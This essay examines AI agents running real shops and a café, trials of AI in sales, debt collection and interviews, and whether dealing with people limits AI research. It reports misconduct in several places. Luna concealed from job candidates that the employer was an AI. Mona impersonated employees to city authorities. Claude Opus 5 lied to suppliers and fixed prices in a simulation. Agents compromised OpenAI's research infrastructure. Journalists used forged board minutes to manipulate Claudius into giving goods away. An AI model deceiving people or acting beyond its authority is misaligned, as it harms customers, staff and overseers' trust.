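Running a shop gives much faster feedback than teaching, because a shopkeeper can count the takings every evening. Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real settings, have put language models in charge of small businesses with real customers, suppliers and staff. Most of the businesses lost money, but only part of the losses came from how the models dealt with people.

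### An office shop in two phases

In early 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

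Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, and it refused orders for harmful items. But it lost money. Customers talked it into handing out discount codes and giving things away, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without looking anything up. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sold for $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee pointed out that 99% of its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

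Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius also got customer records, better web search and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. A second agent, the "chief executive" Seymour Cash, seems to have helped much less. After it was added, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Both agents ran on the same model, so they tended to make the same mistakes.

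Anthropic hadn't trained either model to keep a shop, so the improvement counts against the strict version of premise 2. Live customers still mattered, because their tricks showed the staff running the experiment which rules and tools Claudius needed, and the staff did much of the learning. The customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts, which made Claudius's job easier.

They then found other weaknesses. One employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the company had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg", and Claudius ended up announcing that a colleague called Mihir had been elected chief executive.

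### Seventy journalists

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. To Vima republished the account by Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine. It had no locks or sensors, so payment depended on customers' honesty. According to Futurism, Claudius started with $1,000, was eventually free to place orders of up to $80, and at first firmly refused to buy a PlayStation.

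Claudius followed the rules while only a few people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them spent more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a day of free goods. Another cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. By the time it had also bought and given away a PlayStation, a live fish and some wine, it was more than $1,000 in debt.

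The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour Cash in charge. It refused price cuts for a while. Then the journalist who had invented the Soviet machine produced forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers and all for-profit sales. Seymour Cash argued but eventually gave in, and everything was free again.

A shop with this many hostile customers needs a very high level of resistance. Suppose Claudius would see through 97% of attempts to trick it, and each of 70 people tries once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

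1 − 0.97⁷⁰ ≈ 0.88

A single trick made everything in this machine free for everyone, whereas a human salesperson who is tricked usually loses one sale. Few real shops have 70 customers working together to bankrupt them, so the newsroom results are better evidence of Claudius's weakest point than of how it would do on an ordinary day.

### Luna's shop in San Francisco

In 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna about $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired two full-time workers after interviewing candidates by phone. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, it didn't tell candidates that the employer was an AI when it judged that this would put them off. SFist (2026) reports that the shop opened in April, but Luna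 had failed to schedule any staff for opening day.

Thirteen days in, Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing and that it had arranged to sell local artists' work on consignment. Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* lists mistakes Luna made, including stocking too many toilet seat covers and having no window displays.

Luna, an AI store manager, was lenient with its staff. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* describes it answering "no worries" when staff were late, granting days off that forced the shop to close, and offering to lend an employee money. In August it dismissed someone for the first time. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It had given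 warnings and arranged extra training, but it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to find its policy and reconsider. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

By September, about $60,000 was left. An SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. Revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The reporter had to buy an Olipop soft drink from Luna by telephone, and Luna misheard the name as "lollipop".

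### Mona's café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its second shop, a café in Stockholm, in mid-April 2026. It was managed by an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Mona obtained permits, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired two baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), which draws on Andon Labs' own report, gives sales of 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, in the first two weeks.

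Mona also made two unusual deals. A customer paid $952 for 300 coffee vouchers to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the sales figure includes both deals, they made up more than a quarter of it. The vouchers worked out at $3.17 a cup, which may not have been a good price for the café, but Mona did find buyers for something other than its usual food and drink orders.

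Mona's purchasing was much worse. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times, which led to expensive emergency deliveries, and once placed ten orders with the same supplier in 48 hours. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins.

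As a manager, Mona forgot holiday requests, messaged staff at night and asked them to pay for supplies themselves, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to the city authorities.

The money went quickly. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that less than $5,000 was left from a starting sum of more than $21,000, although much of the spending had gone to one-time setup costs. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) gives a larger starting sum of 300,000 kronor, or about $32,000, of which only 18,486 kronor remained in June.

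The café was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in. If each sale averaged 60 kronor, ten would bring in 600 kronor a day, compared with an average of about 3,100 in the first two weeks. Curiosity probably brought in many of the first customers.

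### Which failures involved people

Many of the errors came from poor memory and stock control. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames Mona's duplicate orders on its limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona can place it again. The unstaffed opening day and the lost attendance policy look like similar failures. Better records might solve this, as they did when Claudius could see what its stock had cost, but practising on thousands of customers wouldn't.

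Giving in to manipulation is a failure of skill in dealing with people. Anthropic suspects that the models did so largely because they were trained to be helpful, which left them acting like a friend who wants to be nice. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that agents running seven vending machines at AI-related companies also put pleasing customers ahead of profit. If Anthropic is right, the models' weakness with customers came partly from human feedback. More feedback of that kind could make a worse shopkeeper, and Claudius instead needed feedback from someone who would lose money when it gave a discount.

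Misreading people is harder to identify. Messaging baristas at night and asking them to pay for supplies both suggest a poor sense of what employees will put up with. Luna's patience with the late worker could be another example, but Luna had also lost the policy that required it to act. Some of the bad behaviour doesn't fit this category. Luna may have been right that candidates would avoid an AI employer, in which case it treated them badly despite understanding them.

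The remaining problem was that few people wanted what the businesses sold. Many people walk past Luna's shop, so its stock is a more likely cause than its location. Mona's café is in a residential area of a city with many other cafés.

Newer models haven't solved this either. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, but sold nothing. The rules barred the agents from pitching to strangers, so they couldn't use much of a salesperson's skill, and few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours.

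None of these businesses had a similar human-run business to compare it with. About a fifth of new American businesses close within a year, and a person might also have lost money selling candles and board games on that street. The overall losses are therefore weak evidence that AI managers did worse than people, but the errors no competent person would make, such as the one with the eggs, are strong evidence.

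### The same models in a simulated business

Andon Labs began with a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending machine business that starts with $500. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the model manages stock, prices and supplier negotiations for a simulated year, and its score is the average of five runs. The table lists approximate scores from Andon Labs and what the same models did with real customers.

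| Model | Average result in simulation | Result with real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | $1,600 (first version) | Lost money in Anthropic's office; gave away the newsroom's stock |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3,800 (second version) | Few loss-making weeks at Anthropic; gave away the newsroom's stock |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $7,200 (second version) | Spent about $40,000 of $100,000 in San Francisco |

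Even these scores are far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy would make in the second version. But Sonnet 3.7 failed in the office even though it had beaten the one person who tried the first version, who finished with $844.

The first simulation was unlikely to predict that failure because its customers never asked for discounts. A formula determined how many items they bought at each price. The second version added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. It still doesn't simulate journalists presenting forged board minutes, and it only includes products that people buy from vending machines, so it can't test whether a model would fill a shop with candles.

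Simulation can also reward behavior that would hurt a real business. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a competition between three simulated vending businesses. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), it broke 11 agreements with competitors and lied to suppliers. Some of those agreements fixed prices, which is illegal in most countries, and real suppliers may stop dealing with a customer who lies. Opus 5 was too ruthless in a simulation, while Claudius was too generous with people, but the comparison is loose because they are different models.

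Developers can narrow the gap with data from the real businesses. In his talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) explains how the operating histories of shops and cafés can become tests that any model can repeat. For example, once a journalist has forged the minutes, a simulated customer can present them to a new model a thousand times overnight. Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026 Petersson thought AI was close to human performance at running a vending machine, but that the shop and the café were messier.

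### Trials of narrower jobs

Researchers can run much better experiments on single tasks such as sales calls, because a company makes thousands of similar ones. In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues published a trial in which a financial company randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to highly structured sales calls from a chatbot or a human. When customers didn't know they were talking to a machine, the chatbot sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start of the call that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by 79.7%.

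Those chatbots predate large language models, so even a fairly simple program could match good salespeople when the call followed a script. Better technique may not remove the obstacle of disclosure, since customers were reacting to the caller being a chatbot. Disclosure might matter less now, because the effect was smaller among customers who had used AI before, and far more people have used it since 2019. Companies can't always avoid the problem by not disclosing the chatbot. For example, California prohibits using an undisclosed bot to mislead people into buying something online.

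Lu Fang and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials of generative AI at an international online retailer in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3%, the largest effect among the seven uses they tested. The size of each effect depended on what shoppers had been getting before, so the trial shows that the chatbot was useful but doesn't show that it could outsell a person.

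James Choi and colleagues (2025) found that AI callers were substantially less effective than humans at collecting missed payments from borrowers. They used a randomised experiment and a comparison of borrowers just either side of a cut-off. Having people take over on the sixth day closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later ones. Choi and colleagues suspect that a promise to a machine feels less binding. If so, this resembles the disclosure effect, and practising on more borrowers would help only if the AI could learn to make promises feel binding. Voice agents have also improved since those calls.

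The best result comes from job interviews. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an AI voice interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human interviews, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still in the job after a month, so the extra recruits stayed about as often as the others. The transcripts showed that the AI got more relevant information out of applicants. Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI.

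An interviewer has to ask good questions and listen. Models can learn to do this from transcripts or simulated users, as the experiments with pharmacists' records and photographs showed. The applicant also wants the conversation to go well, while a late-paying borrower may not, which may partly explain why AI did so much better at interviewing than at debt collection.

### Why management is so hard to test

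No trial of this size exists for an AI that manages people. One obstacle is the number of comparable cases. Suppose the yearly output of similar teams has a standard deviation of 20%, and a better AI manager would raise output by 5%. By the rule of thumb for comparing two averages, a developer needs

16 × 20² / 5² = 256 teams for each version

and a year to see the result. Few companies have 512 similar teams, and fewer would hand them all to an AI. Large effects are easier to find. In 2013 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported an experiment with 28 plants at 17 Indian textile firms, in which consultants' advice on management raised productivity by 17% in the first year. An effect of that size would need only about 22 teams per version.

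Even a trial with hundreds of businesses may not settle whether an AI gives good business advice. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser based on GPT-4, and could not detect an average effect on business performance. Owners who had been doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. A developer who tested the adviser only on successful firms would miss the apparent harm to struggling ones.

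Many managerial decisions also take a long time to judge. Luna has dismissed one person in its first months of business. Whether that was a good decision depends on how the replacement performs and how the remaining staff react. Luna could dismiss people for years without collecting enough cases to learn from.

An instruction's effect can depend on who gives it. In 2021 Siliang Tong and colleagues reported a field experiment in which AI feedback made employees more productive than human managers' feedback did, but telling employees the feedback came from an AI reduced the benefit. The reduction was smaller for people who had been with the company longer. Andon Labs' businesses provide only limited evidence of how staff respond to an AI manager, because Andon Labs employs the staff and guarantees their pay. One of Luna's clerks told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignores its instructions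 to check something in the back of the shop, and that he almost feels like he is running the store himself. He also called Luna a "decent manager" and liked its flexibility about time off. His answers might be different if Luna controlled his wages.

Simulated employees may still be enough for practising some management skills. Ben Weidmann, Yixian Xu and David Deming (2025) had people lead teams of AI agents in solving problems, then measured how much the same people improved the performance of randomly assigned human teams. The two results correlated at 0.81. Leaders who did well with either kind of team asked more questions and took turns more in conversation. Performance with simulated subordinates is therefore a good indicator of who leads well in short tasks. The study tested human leaders, so we don't yet know whether an AI could learn to lead this way. The team members also had no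 careers at stake and had not known the leader for years.

A manager also needs knowledge specific to one organisation, such as that this kitchen has no stove or that this supplier stops taking orders in the afternoon. Training on other cafés wouldn't supply those facts, but a model can learn them without any change to its weights. A human newcomer would look around the kitchen, ask the baristas and remember the answers. Mona could ask too, so its unreliable memory may have held it back more than any lack of practice with people.

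AI managers leave better records than human ones because they give nearly all their instructions in writing or through software that can log them. In September 2026, Andon Labs began offering other companies the platform that runs its businesses, partly to make many more experiments possible. If hundreds of similar firms joined and agreed to random assignment, researchers would have more comparable cases, but they would still have to wait for slow outcomes.

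## Whether AI research must wait for these skills

Mona ran the café in Stockholm poorly, but a model that forgets holiday requests may still be good at fixing software. According to premise 4, however, the capability loop can't continue without human-facing skills.

### Where people come into the work

AI research involves people at seven main points. How much a shortage of skill at interacting with people would delay the research depends on the answers to three questions about each point.

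| Where people come in | Does it take a human-facing skill? | Could AI systems replace the people? | Can research continue during the wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating goals | Some, to find out what people want | Only if people give up the choice | Yes, towards existing goals |
| Giving preference judgements | Very little | Mostly, with reward models | Yes, on tasks a program can check |
| Testing products on users | Yes | Partly, with simulated users | Yes |
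| Coordinating teams | Yes, if people do the research | Yes, if AI agents do it | Only in part |
| Hiring | Yes | Yes, as agents take over the jobs | Usually |
| Securing money and computing power | Yes | No | Yes, until supplies run out |
| Approving releases | Not much | Only if people give up control | Yes, with unreleased models |

The head of ten research teams may have to persuade one team to give its chips to another, but AI agents wouldn't need persuading. The main weakness of self-play would also matter less, because the agents would work with other agents rather than people, and agents that trained together share conventions.

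Something similar has begun on a small scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes teams that held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents got better at fixing such problems, and one team stopped holding the sessions, without any AI system having to learn to run them.

The human work in hiring may shrink in the same way. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's recruiters already use Codex, its coding agent, as their main AI tool, and AI has done well at interviewing job applicants. Scarce experts are a harder problem, because a more persuasive recruiter wouldn't increase their number. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that one project required top specialists in attacking AI systems, and that the number available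 to hire is limited.

The need for money and computing power is most likely to hold up AI research. An AI company has to win over investors, chip makers, electricity companies and local councils, and it can't replace any of them with a program. But its executives can keep doing the negotiating, and better negotiation may not save much time. If a company negotiates for three months and then needs two years to build a data centre, an AI that could finish the negotiations instantly would shorten the project by only 11%.

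Approval takes time mainly because people want to check a system before they trust it. Few people would consider it an improvement if an AI sped up approval by talking them out of checking. Research can also continue with a model that the public can't use yet.

OpenAI's September report describes a case in which work continued during a hold-up. In August 2026, early evidence suggested that the Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, so OpenAI allowed work on it only in more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59%. Researchers used other models instead, which made up for about 85% of the drop, but research that depended on Astra may still have lost time.

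### Amdahl's law and the critical path

How much a slow step matters depends on its share of the total time. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about computers with several processors. If a fraction p of a project's time speeds up by a factor of s and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 of them for research that AI can speed up and 10 for meetings that can't go any faster. If the research becomes ten times as fast, it takes 9 days and the project takes 19, making the project 5.3 times as fast. If the research becomes a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days, making it 9.2 times as fast. Even if the research took no time, the 10 days of meetings would remain, so the project can't become more than ten times as fast.

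The law applies to serial time, which is the time taken by steps that have to happen one after another. Suppose the company is also training an AI sales agent, and this takes a year of live calls. The researchers don't use the sales agent, so none of the work in their 100 days has to wait for it. Its training is off the critical path and wouldn't delay the next research model even if the calls took ten years.

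A task can move onto the critical path when everything else speeds up. If the 10 days of meetings are with investors and can happen during the research, they add nothing to the project's 90 days. But once the research is nine times as fast, it also takes 10 days, and any further speed-up leaves the researchers waiting for the investors. The company can avoid this by raising enough money for twenty projects at once, which reduces the meetings to half a day per project.

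Amdahl's law also assumes that the slow work stays the same, whereas a company can find ways to do less of it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, used this idea to interpret a figure from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's staff added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. If half of their time originally went on other work, and every piece of code still needed as much of that work, faster coding could at most have doubled the amount of code.

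An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work got faster too, that each piece of code needed less of that work, or that much of the extra code was worth less. A commenter on Kwa's post favoured something like the last explanation, suggesting that a company can now try more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. If so, customers' reactions may limit how fast products improve, even though the code is easy to write.

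People may not be the main source of delay in research anyway. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers the guess that making researchers' work five times as fast would double overall progress. Under Amdahl's law, this corresponds to

2 = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/5), so p ≈ 0.63

The remaining 37% of the time would go on something other than researchers' work, such as waiting for experiments to run. Anthropic's more pessimistic estimate implies that the work would have to become about forty times as fast to double progress (p ≈ 0.51). Even an AI that was very good with people would not shorten the part of the delay that comes from computers.

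### What the AI companies have measured

In November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on how well agents do the tasks that its researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Performance was very uneven across types of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

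These figures cover only tasks that someone chose to delegate. A researcher who wants another team's chips probably talks to that team in person, so the success rate doesn't measure how well an agent would have handled the conversation. The mix of tasks also changed during the year, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

OpenAI's September report divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up very little of the text that agents produced. The News International's *OpenAI's own data shows AI automates execution, not decisions* (2026) reports that the largest increase was in code. But the amount of text is a poor guide to importance, since a decision to cancel a project may take one sentence.

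In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tried to measure all of its research and development. It estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The estimate weights each task by the time people would spend on it.

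According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI did. None of the work was fully autonomous. But Claude was rating its own contribution, and the sample could easily miss human-facing work that leaves no record, such as an agreement two managers reach over lunch.

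A share of the work also isn't a speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

and even that treats working hours as if they were serial time. Most of the benefit may come from tasks that people still lead. IT之家 reports that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

METR tried to measure how much faster AI models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when they included other developers' models.

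According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

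The need to deal with people clearly hasn't stopped this acceleration, but it may be too early to see such a limit. If a tenth of the serial time is stuck at human speed, making the rest 2.1 times as fast is enough to make the whole 1.9 times as fast. Making the whole nine times as fast would require making the rest 81 times as fast. A bottleneck that hardly matters in 2026 could therefore matter a great deal once agents do most of the research.

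METR's estimate covers progress on well-defined tasks, such as coding problems with clear answers. If models were improving at these tasks twice as fast as before, the estimate would be the same whether or not they were also improving faster at teaching or managing.

The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report mostly complained about agents' research judgement rather than their manners. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

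### Whether research itself has to be learned in the world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI research to face the same speed limit as other work. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes progress, in their view, as four steps: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws slowly adapt. Each step depends on the one before, but the earlier steps can advance only with feedback from the later ones. Their main example is self-driving cars. The history of Waymo's cars goes back twenty years, even though Waymo can train them in simulation.

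In slides for a talk, Narayanan writes that "Learning from the internet is over" and that AI now has to learn by doing. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he says AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations. In a passage that O'Reilly quotes, he and Kapoor say they don't expect self-improving AI to be an exception.

This argument is convincing for hospitals and schools, but an AI company is also a real organisation doing real tasks. Its researchers can start using a new coding agent the day it works and report problems that same day. Tom Reed, who argues that there is a bottleneck, makes an exception for coding for this reason and says that Anthropic clearly benefits from being its own customer.

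The comparison with cars is also weaker for research, since a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time. But some failures do more harm. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. If such incidents become more common as agents become more capable, research may need some of the caution that slowed self-driving cars.

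Reed argued more broadly to Transformer that AI needs real-world experience to master research in the first place. Besides coordination, he had in mind skills such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising, running enormous computer clusters and making their chips. He considered what would happen if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions. He thinks that developers would first need months of recordings, that their first attempt to use them would fail, and that many such delays would stretch an AI take-off by several years.

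Of the skills on that list, only coordination clearly depends on how other people respond. An experiment's design can be judged by whether the result answers the question, and a chip's design by whether the chip works. Reed may well be right that AI has too little data on these skills, but AI would then lack knowledge about machines and research, not practice with people. That would support the claim of a general data bottleneck but give little support to premise 4.

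Forethought accepts part of the broader argument. It thinks missing data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of data on coding but much less on research judgement. Developers might have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the job. But they can watch an agent fail and design practice for that exact failure. They also work in the same building as the researchers whose skills they need to capture, whereas developers of an AI fundraiser have no such access to donors.

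### Finding an efficient learner without the tasks it is for

Forethought's case against a lasting bottleneck depends on the order of events. First, AI becomes as good as people at AI research, using today's data-hungry methods. Automated researchers then find a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. Developers use that method to teach AI the rest of the economy's skills, including those that involve people. The second step is the disputed one, because the automated researchers would have to find the method mostly by working on digital tasks.

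Forethought and Reed draw opposite lessons from human evolution. Reed points out that evolution had a varied set of real problems to work with, and doubts that researchers confined to a data centre could tell which of two learning methods was better without such a set. Forethought replies that evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, and that people now use it for string theory. It argues that if a blind process produced a method that works so far outside its original setting, developers who deliberately test for this should do better.

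In the test Forethought proposes, developers invent a method using some digital tasks, such as maths and coding. They then try it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or a badly designed government computer system, along with a few real-world tasks. If it fails, they change it and start again. Methods do sometimes transfer to very different tasks. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, and the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, was invented for text but also works for images and sound.

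However, those successes came in areas that supplied what the method needed. AlphaZero could learn Go because the rules determine who has won. Diplomacy is a better test. DORA, trained only through self-play, beat top players in the two-player version but did not do well in the seven-player game, where it needed other players' help. A method that succeeds on a dozen digital tasks could have a similar weakness that appears only when it interacts with people.

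But researchers fixed DORA's weakness using recorded human games, and needed live players only to test how well the new system played. This fits Forethought's view that a small amount of real-world testing can be enough.

Developers can also imitate some of what makes people hard to learn from. They could create digital tasks where success depends partly on luck, or where the score arrives weeks late and rewards the wrong thing. A method that works on these tasks would be less likely to fail with people for the same reasons. But developers can't know in advance whether their artificial noise and bias resemble the real kind.

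Checking this may not take very long for quick skills. Suppose developers compare two learning methods on 30 short human-facing tasks, and each method gets 200 conversations with real people per task. That makes

2 × 30 × 200 = 12,000 conversations

which is fewer than the researchers needed to show that AI persuades better than experts. A company with millions of users could collect them in a day. If each task took a year to show results, though, the comparison would take at least a year, and any improved method would need another.

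If a learner sees only whether each customer bought something, even the best possible one needs the salesperson's 13,000 conversations to detect a small improvement, because fewer conversations don't contain enough information. A better learner could get more from each conversation by paying attention to what customers say, and it could start with better guesses about what works. Both would reduce the number of conversations needed, but nobody knows by how much.

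Reed also objects that for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist, so a tenfold gain in efficiency wouldn't help. That claim is too strong for persuasion, where models trained mostly on text already beat experts, but it is closer to the truth for AI managers, since hardly any employees have worked for one.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, doubts that an efficient learner is close. Patel (2025) observes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies were paying for training environments to teach models individual skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be a waste of effort if they were about to have a system that learns as people do. Reed describes engineers spending a week on an environment to correct a single fault. This is good evidence that the companies didn't have an efficient learner at the time,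 but weaker evidence about what automated researchers could find later, because a company might sensibly pay for Excel training environments while it looks for something better.

Patel thinks progress may come through deployment instead. On the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he describes a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI systems learn from doing many different jobs across the economy. An AI salesperson could then get the practice that a data centre can't provide, and its copies could share what they learned.

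This future also requires a method for learning on the job, and Patel expects models' value to jump suddenly once someone finds one. He and Forethought therefore agree that much depends on a better way of learning. They disagree mainly about how soon it will come and whether AI research can advance rapidly before AI has spread through the economy.

Reed's argument is strongest for a data centre with no outside contact, whereas AI companies have users, customers, employees and enough money to recruit test subjects. He would answer that this still makes progress depend on deployment. Forethought also assumes some access to real tasks, so the remaining question is how much AI companies need. It seems plausible that a modest amount is enough for skills with quick feedback, but Reed has the better case for rare or slow ones, such as managing people over several years.

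### Three possible outcomes

The loop would stop if it needed something that neither AI systems nor people could do. An AI's poor social skills wouldn't stop it, because managers and executives can keep doing the work that involves dealing with people. People could also choose to stop the loop, for instance if investors stopped paying for it or a government banned it. An AI with better social skills wouldn't necessarily change that decision, and it shouldn't.

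The loop could also slow down. If people did the human-facing tasks while AI did the rest, their speed would limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time that automated research takes to produce its rapid advance. It has two problems in mind: AI will have no human textbooks or discussions to learn from when it invents new techniques, and once it surpasses the best experts, it can't get better training data from them. These problems don't involve dealing with people. Reed expects a longer delay, but most of his reasons concern technical experience too. So neither Forethought nor Reed gives much reason to think that human-facing skills in particular would cause a long delay.

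Or the loop could continue and produce systems that are very good at research but much weaker with people. Reed's essay is mainly a warning about this outcome. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI research becomes fully automatic and denies only that systems good at everything would soon follow. His conclusion doesn't require premise 4. An AI could design its successor without help, and the successor could still make mistakes with people, such as giving away a newsroom's PlayStation.

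Persuasion shows that the gap needn't appear in every human-facing skill. Its length would depend on how quickly developers could gather data from people. Forethought suggests that for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would give an AI about 300 years of experience. It expects AI to be able to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the research explosion.

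Companies may not want to hand over such recordings, since their competitors could end up with an AI that has learned how they work. Forethought thinks developers could pay enough to persuade them, or train a separate AI that only the company supplying the data may use. Companies would find the second arrangement easier to accept, but each AI would learn more slowly because it couldn't draw on other firms' records.

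The recordings would also show employees responding to human managers, not to an AI. Although 1,000 people can produce 300 years of experience in four months, no single recording would cover more than four months. An AI could learn from them how managers announce a pay freeze, but not how many staff had left a year later.
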